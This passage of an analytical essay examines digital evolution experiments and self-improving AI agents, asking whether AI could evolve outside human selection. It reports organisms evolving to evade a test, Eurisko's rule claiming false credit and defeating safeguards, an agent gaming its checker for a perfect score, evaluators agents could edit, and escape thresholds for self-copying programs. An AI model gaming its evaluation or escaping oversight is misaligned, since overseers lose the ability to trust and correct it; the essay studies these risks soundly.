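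Some communities also died in a way that fits Eigen's threshold. For a program with a twofold advantage, the threshold limits length to about 690 instructions at one error per 1,000 instructions, and about 1,730 at one error per 2,500. Ray kept the mutation rate fixed in two long runs, and both communities died shortly after their most common programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. He suggested that the genomes had "melted". *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes separate tests by Ray in which communities often died out when mutations hit half or more of the programs in each generation. The fastest improvement without that risk came when mutations hit a quarter.

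### Complex abilities in Avida

A parasite can arise by losing instructions, as the 45-instruction program did. It is harder to see how blind mutation could build an ability that needs many instructions to work together. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied this question in a system called Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003).

Each population in the experiment began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce and do nothing else. Fifteen of its instructions did the copying, and the other 35 were blanks that mutations could fill. Programs competed for processing time, which the paper treats as energy. A program got more processing time by performing any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings.

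The most complex operation, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The language has only one logical instruction, NAND, and a program must use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

The researchers ran populations under different reward schemes and counted how many evolved EQU:

| Operations that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
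|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations that could earn energy only from EQU failed to evolve it because selection did not preserve the simpler operations from which it could have developed. A lack of attempts does not explain the failure, since these populations produced about 21.5 million different genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards. No particular simpler operation was essential, because EQU still evolved when the researchers stopped rewarding any one or two of them.

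Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared with the 111th mutation. The mutation just before it had destroyed a simpler operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever carried that version. When the researchers reversed this harmful mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost that ability. Undirected evolution had therefore reached EQU through a version that any sensible breeder would have discarded.

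The result still depended on rewards that people chose. Performing the simplest operations doubled a program's energy, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. These multipliers combined, so a program that performed all nine operations received about 34 million (2^25) times the energy of a program of the same length that performed none. Avida lies somewhere between a breeding programme and an ecosystem, because nobody picked the parents or designed the mutations, but the researchers decided which abilities to reward and made the rewards extremely large.

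The Avida experiments suggest that software evolving outside the lab would be more likely to develop abilities that are useful even when partly formed. A program that escaped one kind of virus scanner would leave more copies than a program that escaped none, so evasion could improve by stages. Half of a method for breaking into a computer is usually useless, so blind evolution would be much more likely to produce evasion than the ability to break in.

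### Evading a test

The best-known case of digital organisms escaping an experimenter's control also comes from Avida. It appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by Joel Lehman and many other researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them. A researcher used a separate test to remove organisms with an unwanted trait. The organisms evolved to behave differently in the test than in the main population, so the test stopped removing those with the trait.

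The organisms were not aware of being tested. Some difference between the test and ordinary life affected how their code ran, and those that happened to behave acceptably in the test survived. If one such organism in a population of 3,600 had an advantage of 11 copies to every 10 made by the others, its descendants would be the majority after about 86 generations, provided its line survived the first few. The Avida populations that Lenski and colleagues studied ran for nearly 16,000 generations of the original ancestor.

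This is good evidence for the claim by Müller and colleagues that imperfect control selects for escape. The escape required organisms that kept reproducing by themselves and a test that differed from normal conditions in some way their code could respond to, but it did not require intelligence, intention or a history of deception. Developers who test AI models also worry about the second condition, but the first condition does not hold when people make all the copies.

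The case comes from a collection of anecdotes, and researchers are more likely to remember a test that failed strangely than the many that worked. It shows that blind selection can defeat a test, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Self-copiers from random bytes

Tierra and Avida both started with a human-written program that copied itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes instead and had no rule that rewarded one program over another.

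The main experiment started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each in a shared computer memory. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, including two that copied a byte from one place to another. In each round, the computer joined programs end to end in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and then separated the halves. A program could overwrite parts of itself or its partner as it ran, and the changes remained after the two were separated.

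Most early changes had no lasting effect. But in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the memory within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the memory's contents, because many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation, and happened in about half of the runs in one such version.

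Self-copiers were seldom present at the start. Only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 rounds. Even when the researchers planted a working self-copier by hand, it took over within 128 rounds only 22 per cent of the time. A partner can overwrite a lone self-copier before it has made any copies, much as a useful mutation can die out by chance in a small population.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. Two years later, several members of the same Google team revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a way of recognising a single self-copier before it spread, which allowed them to separate the first appearance of self-copying from the takeover. They then compared the interacting programs with simply generating random ones:

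| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs that run in pairs and rewrite one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, with every value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the interacting programs write shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

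The number 64 helps because it is the length of a program. A program that contains it can more easily set its reading and writing positions one program apart, which it must do to copy itself onto its neighbour.

With the right mixture of bytes, random search found self-copiers faster than interaction did. But without interaction, no program can take over a memory, however good it is at copying. Knierim and colleagues also blocked the programs from building up long copied passages in stages. Self-copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over.

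Whether self-copying programs arise by chance depends largely on how common they are among the possible programs, which the language's designers determine. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs by random search in another language, Lisp. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and sometimes jumps to another point in the program. The shortest self-copier they could write took 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a variant of it. No self-copiers arose by chance in either language, but planted ones often took over, and did so quickly.

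An AI system that needs billions of weights and a server to run on would never arise this way. If such a system copied itself, the ability would come from its design or training. The experiments are relevant to AI mainly because of what happened after the first self-copying program appeared. The programs that copied themselves best filled the population, even though there was no goal and there were no rewards.

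### Language models in Core War

Core War, a game from 1984, sets programs called warriors against each other inside a simulated computer. The warriors share one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and each tries to make the others crash, for example by writing an invalid instruction where an opponent is about to run one. A warrior can also start extra processes. *CodeClash* (2025), a software-engineering benchmark that includes the game, explains that a warrior loses only when all of its processes have stopped.

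Ray wrote in 1991 that Core War programs could copy themselves but were unlikely to evolve. Researchers have since bred these programs, called warriors, by random mutation, though mostly for small versions of the game. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model make the changes instead. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a short manual for Redcode and an existing warrior, and asked it for a change that might improve the warrior. The computer then ran battles, grouped the warriors by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and kept the best in each group. This prevented one early success from crowding out designs that might later lead to better ones.

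The score rewarded survival and the removal of rivals. In a fight between two warriors, the computer spread two points evenly over the battle, and the warriors still alive at each moment shared that moment's points. If one warrior died a quarter of the way through, it got 0.25 and its opponent got 1.75.

A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat, on average, 1.7 per cent of 294 warriors written by people. Kumar and colleagues then ran a separate search against each human warrior, with 1,000 rounds of modification and selection. Together, the winners of these searches beat 89 per cent of the human warriors. But the winners were specialists, and each one on average beat or drew with only 28 per cent of the human warriors.

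The researchers next made each new warrior fight the winners of earlier rounds. Over successive rounds, the new warriors did better against human-written warriors they had never faced, and one beat 80 per cent of them. Fighting many past winners instead of only the latest also reduced circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77 per cent. Warriors from separate runs tended to become more alike in behaviour while their code stayed different, which is relevant to how predictable such evolution is.

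Ray dealt with brittleness by changing the language so that random mutations would do less damage. Kumar and colleagues instead kept a brittle language and used a model to make changes based partly on what the code did. They did not run the same search with random mutations, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the model contributed.

The evolution was also directed, because a language model proposed the changes and the researchers' scoring rule selected among them. The warriors became better at destroying other programs because their score depended on it. Kumar and colleagues expect that deployed language models will also begin to compete and adapt to one another, but the model in their experiment never changed.

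### Where digital evolution stalls

Ray's results suggest that evolution in Tierra kept slowing down, even though he described it as open-ended. Under settings that favoured small size, the shortest self-copier shrank from 80 instructions to 22, and the number of steps it needed to reproduce fell from 839 to 146, before improvement stopped. In other runs, improvement stopped at 27 or 30 instructions, even when Ray let the runs continue much longer. The programs in those runs had reached designs that no small change could improve, although a better design existed.

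When the settings favoured neither small nor large programs, a community could stay much the same for more than a billion executed instructions, then shift within one or two million to programs of about 400 to 800 instructions. Ray had not seen the programs in these communities grow substantially larger than that. In one run that favoured large programs, genomes grew beyond 23,000 instructions, but he reports no new ability that came with the added length.

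Evolution also produced real inventions. At the end of one run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one. Human programmers use the same trick, called loop unrolling, to make programs run faster.

The other systems also have limits. Avida offered nine rewards, and once a program had earned all nine, it could improve only by copying itself faster. In *Digital Red Queen*, the warriors' behaviour changed less in later rounds, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of the opposition. The random-byte experiments went on changing after the first takeover, sometimes through several waves of better self-copiers. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say it is an open question how much complexity can arise this way.

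These stalls are weaker evidence about AI than they might seem. Tierra held a few hundred programs at a time and Avida 3,600, in worlds that contained little except memory, processor time and other programs. Once a program copied itself efficiently and dealt with its neighbours, it had almost nothing left to improve. The internet contains far more to exploit, including people, so evolution there might take much longer to run out of improvements, though no experiment has tested this.

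### What the designers supplied

Each of these worlds made self-copying easier than it is on an ordinary computer. Tierra let a program run its neighbours' code. A modern operating system normally keeps one program out of another's memory, so the 45-instruction parasite would fail there at its first step. In the random-byte experiments, the language had instructions for copying, and the computer ran every program repeatedly, whether or not it did anything useful.

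Most of the evolved programs could not work outside their simulators, because they were written in languages that no real processor can run. Ray intended this, because he thought that machine code evolving on real computers might produce viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. He also suspected that real machine code was too brittle to evolve much, in which case there was little to fear.

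Agüera y Arcas and colleagues weakened that reassurance when they repeated their experiment with the instructions of the Z80, a 1970s processor that they simulated in software. Self-copying programs arose among random programs of 16 bytes. The early ones used the processor's temporary storage area to copy themselves onto neighbouring programs. Better ones, which used the processor's instructions for copying blocks of memory, usually replaced them. Self-copying programs only two bytes long also arose with the instructions of the Intel 8080.

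Real machine code can therefore give rise to self-copiers and support some evolution, at least in very short programs. But these self-copiers relied on the Z80 simulator, which joined each program to a neighbour, set the storage area so that writing to it altered the neighbour, and redirected any attempt to reach memory outside the pair. On a real machine, a 16-byte self-copier of this kind would only be data, because nothing would cause the machine to run it.

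### Which view the results favour

The experiments support Müller and colleagues on cheating. Parasites appeared in Tierra within a few dozen generations at most, from an ancestor that could only copy itself, and organisms in Avida evolved to evade a test without understanding anything. These cases do not fit Boudry's claim that such traits need a long history of blind selection. He could correctly reply that nothing that evolved in these worlds resembles a system that seeks dominance over people. But several thousand generations took less than a day in 1991, so even selection over many generations may give people little time to notice.

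The results support Boudry's view of the starting point. Every population that evolved parasites or evaded a test already consisted of programs that could copy themselves without human help, in a world someone had built to let them do so. Without that ability, selection would have favoured parasitism or evasion only if the experimenter had chosen it.

The experiments are least informative about systems that direct their own development, because no digital organism ever proposed a change to itself for a reason. *Digital Red Queen* comes closest, because it uses a language model that can make useful changes to brittle code. If AI systems began copying themselves in the open, the brittleness that Ray counted on would offer much less protection against variants written by a language model.

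## Who does the selecting when AI agents rewrite AI agents

Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program whose rules could rewrite one another. The rules were heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying a narrower version of an idea that has proved too broad. Each rule had a numerical rating, which rose when the rule helped produce a valuable discovery. Rules with high ratings had more influence on what Eurisko did next.

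One of the rules that Eurisko wrote soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat watched it to find out why, and saw that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule discovered something valuable. He had trouble preventing this because the rules could change all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small part of the program that the rules could not change.

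Lenat had decided what Eurisko should reward, but he had not chosen that rule. Researchers who now let AI agents rewrite AI agents similarly write the evaluator, the test or score that determines which variants to keep, and a computer applies it. How much of the selection humans control depends on whether the agents can alter the evaluator and whether anyone examines the variants that are kept.

### Changes that usually run

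Eurisko also faced the brittleness that Ray later encountered. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984) that Eurisko's predecessor, AM, had succeeded partly because of the language Lisp. AM made small changes to short Lisp programs that represented mathematical ideas, and Lisp is close enough to mathematics that many of the altered programs also represented ideas. Heuristics took much more code, and small changes to them seldom produced anything useful. Lenat therefore designed a new language for Eurisko in which heuristics consisted of short pieces, much as Ray later designed a less brittle language for Tierra.

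Language models make such special languages unnecessary. A model trained on a large amount of human-written code can usually change an ordinary program without breaking it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) traces this use of models to a project called Evolution through Large Models, which treated them as "intelligent mutation operators". If one random edit in 1,000 left a program working, compared with eight in ten of a model's edits, a researcher who wanted 64 working variants would need about 64,000 random edits but only about 80 from the model.

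A language model also does some selecting before any test is run. It can compare several changes and propose only the one that looks most promising, whereas a copying error involves no comparison. The people who trained the model influenced which changes it picks, though probably without thinking about the evolution of agents.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that controls how the model works. The model's weights stayed fixed while the code evolved, including the agent's tools, its prompts and the order of its steps.

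The system keeps an archive of agents, which began with a single simple one. That agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them completely. Each cycle starts when the system picks a parent from the archive by lottery. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the share of test tasks that the agent solved, and *n* is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few chances to reproduce. An agent that solved half the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. After nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an agent with no offspring that solved a fifth of the tasks. Agents with perfect scores cannot become parents.

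A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It lists possible improvements, chooses one and writes it up as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had, but they see no fundamental reason why the agent could not do the diagnosis itself.

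The new agent then takes a coding test in stages. It first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, an agent attempts another 140 tasks if it has solved more than 40 per cent and ranks among the top two in the archive.

Finally, the system stores the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. A low score makes an agent less likely to reproduce but does not remove it. Keeping low scorers protects lineages like the one Lenski and colleagues found in Avida, where a harmful mutation came just before the most complex ability. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored below their parents.

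### What it gained, and at what cost

After 80 cycles, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One descendant gained a tool for replacing specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

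Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions on both benchmarks. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents did not improve the process of changing them. Its gains soon tapered off. The other version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad rewrite held back every later agent. The full system beat both, but it cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with $10,000 for either reduced version.

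The best agents had not simply memorised their tests. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's share, although its ancestors had never been tested on Polyglot. When the researchers replaced its language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks they gave it, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent with the same model.

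However, the evaluator was partly selecting for luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the best agent scored 38 per cent, about seven points more than on the full benchmark. One would expect such a gap when picking the top score out of many. If 80 agents each had a 30 per cent chance of solving any given task, the luckiest would probably score around 45 per cent on a test of 50 tasks, and anyone who looked only at that score would mistake it for a large improvement.

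The run produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, or roughly six a day. At Hendrycks's rate of a thousand modifications an hour, 80 rewrites would take less than five minutes, so rewriting probably wasn't what slowed the system down. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so evaluation must have accounted for much of the expense. People who control expensive tests have some control over the pace of this kind of evolution, but less as tests become cheaper.

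### Whether this is still breeding

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. In a passage Boudry quotes, they stress that the system's exploration improves its ability to write code as well as its benchmark scores. Each generation can therefore become better at producing the next.

Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks. Success on SWE-bench and Polyglot largely determined which agents had offspring, and no agent reproduced outside the experiment. He compares the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics, a comparison he credits to the chatbot Claude.

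Boudry is right about the system as Zhang and colleagues ran it. When an agent gets better at rewriting itself, the source of variation changes, but the researchers still control which agents reproduce, just as a dog breeder with a new source of useful mutations would still choose which dogs to breed. The researchers wrote the formula for choosing parents, ran the agents in sealed environments with time limits, and monitored the changes to their code.

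But Zhang and colleagues say they kept the agents from altering the archive or the choice of parents largely because their computing budget was limited. This part of the system is ordinary code that a coding agent could in principle edit, and they list letting agents do so as a promising direction for future work. They also suggest letting the tasks themselves evolve. Either change would weaken Boudry's reply, which depends on people setting the conditions of success.

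The researchers also had less control than the word "breeder" implies. In a separate run that targeted a different fault, one agent earned a perfect score without fixing the fault. Zhang and colleagues saw this more often when agents could read the code that checked them. People noticed it by examining what the winning agent had done. The evaluator alone would have treated it as the best agent in the archive. Lo and Zhao's model of a mistaken evaluator shows why a faster search would not have helped.

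### Agents that share what they learn

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its lineages separate, so a useful tool that appears on one branch stays there unless another branch reinvents it. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), agents learn from one another. The system picks two parents at a time and gives each the other's records, including earlier code changes and an unsuccessful attempt at a task. Each parent then draws on both sets of experience to produce a new agent. The agents may change their workflow, tools and prompts.

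The system selects parents by multiplying an agent's score by the square root of its novelty. Novelty is the agent's average distance from the four agents most like it, judged by which tasks they solve. An agent that solves 60 per cent of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. One that solves only 50 per cent but has a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it ranks higher. The agents cannot change this rule or the benchmarks.

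Sharing made a considerable difference. The group system reached 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 88.3 per cent on Polyglot, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced a comparable number of agents reached 56.7 and 68.3 per cent. Both systems switched to a stronger language model partway through, so some of the improvement over their starting scores came from the model, but they followed matching schedules, so the comparison between them is fair. Weng and colleagues also report that their system needed an average of 1.4 rounds to repair a bug in an agent's framework, while the older method needed five.

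Sharing sped up the evolution of higher scores here, although Boudry and Friederich expect it to weaken natural selection. Both can be true, because a breeder who can combine the best features of several lineages has more to choose from. But the result means that mixing lineages offers no protection when the evaluator rewards the wrong thing, because a harmful shortcut with a high score could also spread from one lineage to another.

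The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges a parent agent partly by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of tasks but its descendants average 45, while another solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 55. Someone selecting for long-term improvement should prefer the second. This selection favours agents that produce better agents, without anyone having to define that ability in advance. It also makes it harder for people to explain why a particular agent was selected.

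### When the evaluator is within reach

Yu and colleagues go further in letting a system change its own methods. Their Hyper Algorithm Design Agent works on optimisers, programs that search for the best solution to a problem without knowing the formula behind it. A task agent edits the optimiser's code, while a hyper agent edits the task agent's instructions and its own. The system then trains and tests the new optimiser, stores the result in a family tree and picks another parent.

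Yu and colleagues report that 100 rounds of this, starting from a basic optimiser, produced a "performance leap" of 121.7, 114.7 and 104.3 per cent against the best existing methods on three kinds of problem. The improvement process itself also improved, because the hyper agent could revise its own instructions as it went.

It is less clear than in the earlier systems whether the evaluator is protected from changes. Yu and colleagues include the evaluation protocol in the optimiser's project and describe the project's source files as editable. The hyper agent has access to every editable file, although it rarely edited the project itself. Unless the scoring code is locked separately, the system can change how it is scored, as Eurisko could before Lenat protected part of the program.

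Locking the code would not necessarily be enough. The score measures how much of the possible improvement an optimiser achieves:

score = (starting value − final value) ÷ (starting value − best possible value)

Lower values are better. If the best possible value is 0, an optimiser that goes from 100 to 20 scores 0.8, while one that goes from 1,000 to 20 scores 0.98, even though it has found nothing better. Since an optimiser can influence its own starting guess, selection could favour optimisers that start from worse guesses, without anyone altering the scoring code. This problem is hypothetical, and the researchers could avoid it by using the same starting points for every optimiser.

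Some researchers deliberately let the evaluator change. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which evaluators and agents evolve together. It runs in separate periods, which are meant to keep the scoring stable enough for selection to work. A changing evaluator can prevent agents from exploiting one fixed test indefinitely, but the people who wrote the first test no longer know exactly what later agents had to do to succeed.

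| System | What it may change | What decides which variants reproduce | Whether it can change the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its rules, including rules for changing rules | Ratings of each rule's worth | Yes, until Lenat protected part of the code |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and workflow | Coding benchmarks and a fixed lottery | No |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Its tools, prompts and workflow | Coding benchmarks and a fixed measure of novelty | No |
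| Hyper Algorithm Design Agent | The optimiser and both agents' instructions | The optimiser's score and its number of offspring | Possibly, since the evaluation protocol is among the project's files |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents and evaluators | Evaluators that evolve with the agents | Yes, by design |

### Safety that nobody selected for

An evaluator can work as intended and still let an agent lose something important. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful results nobody intended. The researchers looked for it in four parts of an agent that can change (the model, memory, tools and workflow) and found problems in all of them. Agents became less reliable at refusing harmful requests after building up a memory of past work. Some also wrote and reused tools with security holes.

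One of their examples is a customer-service agent that remembers which of its actions earned high ratings. Refunds please customers, so the agent starts offering them to people who did not ask. No attacker is involved, and every step is a reasonable response to the ratings. The company wanted both satisfied customers and a sensible refund policy, but the ratings measured only satisfaction.

Gong and colleagues list six ways in which repeated self-improvement can go wrong, including drift in goals, which they call intent drift. Another is "evaluator drift and selection distortion". The standard for judging modifications may itself change, or a biased standard may stay fixed and keep favouring the wrong variants. For example, language models that act as judges have shown biases towards answers in a particular position or style. If developers revise such a judge using outputs it approved earlier,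 its biases may grow.

They propose making safety a condition of selection instead of checking it afterwards. Suppose one update lets an agent complete 62 tasks out of 100 within its permissions, while another completes 66 but ignores its permissions in five of them. An evaluator that counts only completed tasks will keep the second update, while one that rejects every update with a violation will keep the first. The stricter evaluator therefore ends up with an agent that completes four fewer tasks than that of a competitor who does not apply the rule.

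The rule works only for violations that the test can detect, and later violations may be harder to trace. Gong and colleagues point to experiments in which a model passed on a trait through training data that showed no obvious sign of it. Deleting the model that first had the trait would not remove it from models trained on its output. They also warn that finding the same fault in several descendants does not prove they inherited it, because each might have acquired it separately from a common cause.

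This evidence supports the claim by Müller and colleagues that breeding can go wrong while people are in charge. It gives weaker support to their prediction of selfish AI. An agent that gives away refunds harms the company, but it doesn't help itself spread unless managers keep and copy agents because of their ratings. Most of these studies also don't follow an agent through enough rounds to show whether small losses of safety keep building up.

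### Why many loops level off

If a system could keep improving itself indefinitely using only its own judgement, people would matter much less as selectors. So far, most such loops have soon stopped improving. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reviews several examples, including Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. Self-Refine's gains level off after a few rounds. In other experiments, models without outside feedback failed to correct errors in their reasoning, and their answers often got worse when they tried.

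Both results come from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since, but the underlying problem is more general. A system that misjudges an answer when writing it may misjudge it in the same way when checking it, in which case the check adds little information. A compiler, a mathematical proof checker or software tests can supply information the system lacked, which helps explain why self-improvement has gone furthest in coding.

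Training each generation of models on text that the previous generation wrote can reduce the variation that selection depends on. Rare expressions and ideas tend to drop out, and later models produce a narrower range of text, an effect researchers call model collapse.

Even a good outside test can no longer distinguish between variants once they all pass it. If all the agents in an archive solved every task, their scores would be identical and the selection term in Price's equation would be zero. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep improving in a longer run. At 50 per cent on SWE-bench, it still had tasks left to solve, but it depended on a frozen language model that limited what better tools could achieve. Later results from Weng and colleagues, who used newer models, suggest that much of the limit came from the model.

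*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains the levelling off differently, proposing that lasting self-improvement requires a system to simulate its own operation well enough to judge a change before making it. Current language models fall short by that standard because they have only partial access to their own workings. The proposal is a hypothesis based on an analogy with von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, and nobody has measured where such a threshold would lie. Biological evolution does not require this ability, since bacteria improve without simulating themselves.

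The levelling off therefore partly supports Boudry. Present systems need an external evaluator, which people provide in the laboratory. But the evaluator need not be human. A trading agent can learn from its profits, and a program that copied itself could change over generations depending on which copies survived. Neither signal requires a benchmark or runs out once the agent has solved a fixed number of tasks.

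### Selection by the market

Outside the laboratory, public AI models already form large family trees. People download a model, train it further and publish the result, which others may adapt in turn. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked adapted models to the ones they came from. They then compared related models using the information published about them, such as licences, languages and descriptions.

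Models from the same family resembled one another more than unrelated models did, so traits were heritable. But siblings (models adapted from the same parent) tended to be more alike than parents and their offspring. Blind mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each offspring has a 10 per cent chance of changing a trait at random, 90 per cent will match the parent. Two siblings will usually match only if neither has changed, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time.

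Siblings can become more alike than parent and offspring if many of them change in the same direction. Let *q* be the share of offspring that make one particular change, while the rest keep the parent's version. Then

match with parent = 1 − *q*

match between siblings = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only when *q*, the chance that an offspring differs from its parent, is more than a half. With *q* = 0.6, for instance, 40 per cent of offspring match their parent, but 52 per cent of sibling pairs match each other. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe the mutations as fast and directed. This calculation covers a single trait, while real models differ in many.

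The models did not always change in ways the original developers wanted. Licences tended to become more permissive from parent to offspring, often in breach of the parent's terms, although a licence is one of the few ways a developer can try to control what happens to a published model. Multilingual models gave rise to models described as English-only, and model descriptions became shorter and relied more on templates.

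These findings provide more evidence about variation than about selection. They show what people changed when they adapted a model, but a common change did not necessarily help models spread. Shorter descriptions, for example, may be common simply because they save uploaders some work. Measuring fitness would require comparing how many further models were derived from variants with a given change and from similar variants without it.

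People are involved at every stage of these family trees and direct the changes, which fits Boudry's answer to the argument about many selectors. But they do not control the whole, since no one decided that licences should loosen or that languages should drop out. The Darwin Gödel Machine reverses this arrangement. A few researchers set one standard for the entire population, and a computer applies it to each agent.

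Companies could let AI agents pick which public model to use, adapt it and publish the result, judging only by price and benchmark scores. No person would then choose the individual models or set a standard for the whole population. The evolution would still be directed, because the agents would be serving their owners' purposes, but it would be close to uncontrolled, even though each company had chosen its own benchmark.

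## Whether AI systems can reproduce and vary without human help

The self-improving agents in these experiments all relied on the researchers' software to make and run their successors. If someone had stopped that software, no more agents would have appeared. For an ecosystem scenario, copies would have to keep appearing without human help and differ in ways that later copies inherit.

### The threshold for growth

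A population spreads only if each copy starts, on average, more than one lasting copy before it is lost. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections and call it *R*. If *R* is below 1, a single escaped program leads to a limited number of copies in all, counting the original:

total copies = 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

If each copy makes an average of 0.3 new copies, one escape yields about 1.4 copies in total. If the average is 0.9, it yields 10. If the average is 1.2, the population grows until it runs short of machines, and the twentieth generation alone has about 38 copies on average.

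Chance strongly affects whether an escaped program becomes established. If copies succeed independently and at random, a program with an *R* of 1.2 will die out after about 69 per cent of single escapes, because the first few copies may leave none of their own. The chance that ten separate escapes would all die out is only about 2 per cent. One failed escape is therefore poor evidence that a program is below the threshold.

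A population that starts below the threshold can still evolve past it, because even a small outbreak that ends by itself can produce a variant that spreads better. This becomes much more likely as *R* approaches 1. Suppose one new copy in 1,000 carries a change that raises *R* above 1. A program with an *R* of 0.9 makes an average of nine new copies per escape, so such a change would appear about once in 111 escapes. With an *R* of 0.3, it would appear about once in 2,300.

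### What worms and viruses have evolved so far

Programs have copied themselves across networks for more than half a century. In 1971 Bob Thomas, at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that left copies behind. It only printed a message, and it could reach at most 28 machines because no others on the network ran the right operating system. Tomlinson also wrote Reaper, which moved across the network deleting Creeper.

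Later worms spread much further. The Morris worm of 1988 checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, and the extra copies slowed many computers to a halt. In 2003 the Slammer worm reached most vulnerable machines in about ten minutes. In 2016 Mirai took over cameras and home routers whose owners had never changed the factory password. All three worms were well above the growth threshold for a while, and their copies did what their programmers had written them to do.

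From about 1990, some virus writers made "polymorphic" viruses, which encrypted most of their code with a new key in each copy so that antivirus software could not recognise them by a fixed sequence of bytes. "Metamorphic" viruses went further and rewrote their instructions into equivalent ones. Virus writers designed both kinds of variation to leave the virus's behaviour unchanged. Because a polymorphic virus also changes its key with every copy, one that escapes detection thanks to its key does not pass that key on, and selection cannot accumulate these differences.

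The nearest thing to natural mutation probably came from Microsoft Word. In the 1990s, Word sometimes damaged the macros (small programs stored inside documents) that made up a virus, and some of the damaged viruses still spread. When two viruses infected the same document, their macros could also combine. Nobody wrote these new variants, but there seems to be no well-documented case of a worm or virus acquiring a complex new function this way. Antivirus companies have put malicious software under strong selection for decades, and people wrote nearly all the improvements that followed.

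This record supports Boudry's doubts about how close dangerous evolution is. The open internet has long supplied copying and selection, but they have not been enough to produce evolved viruses. The brittleness of machine code still seems the most likely explanation. Brittleness is much less of an obstacle to language models, so the absence of evolved viruses is weaker evidence about software that carries a model with it.

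### Tests of AI self-replication

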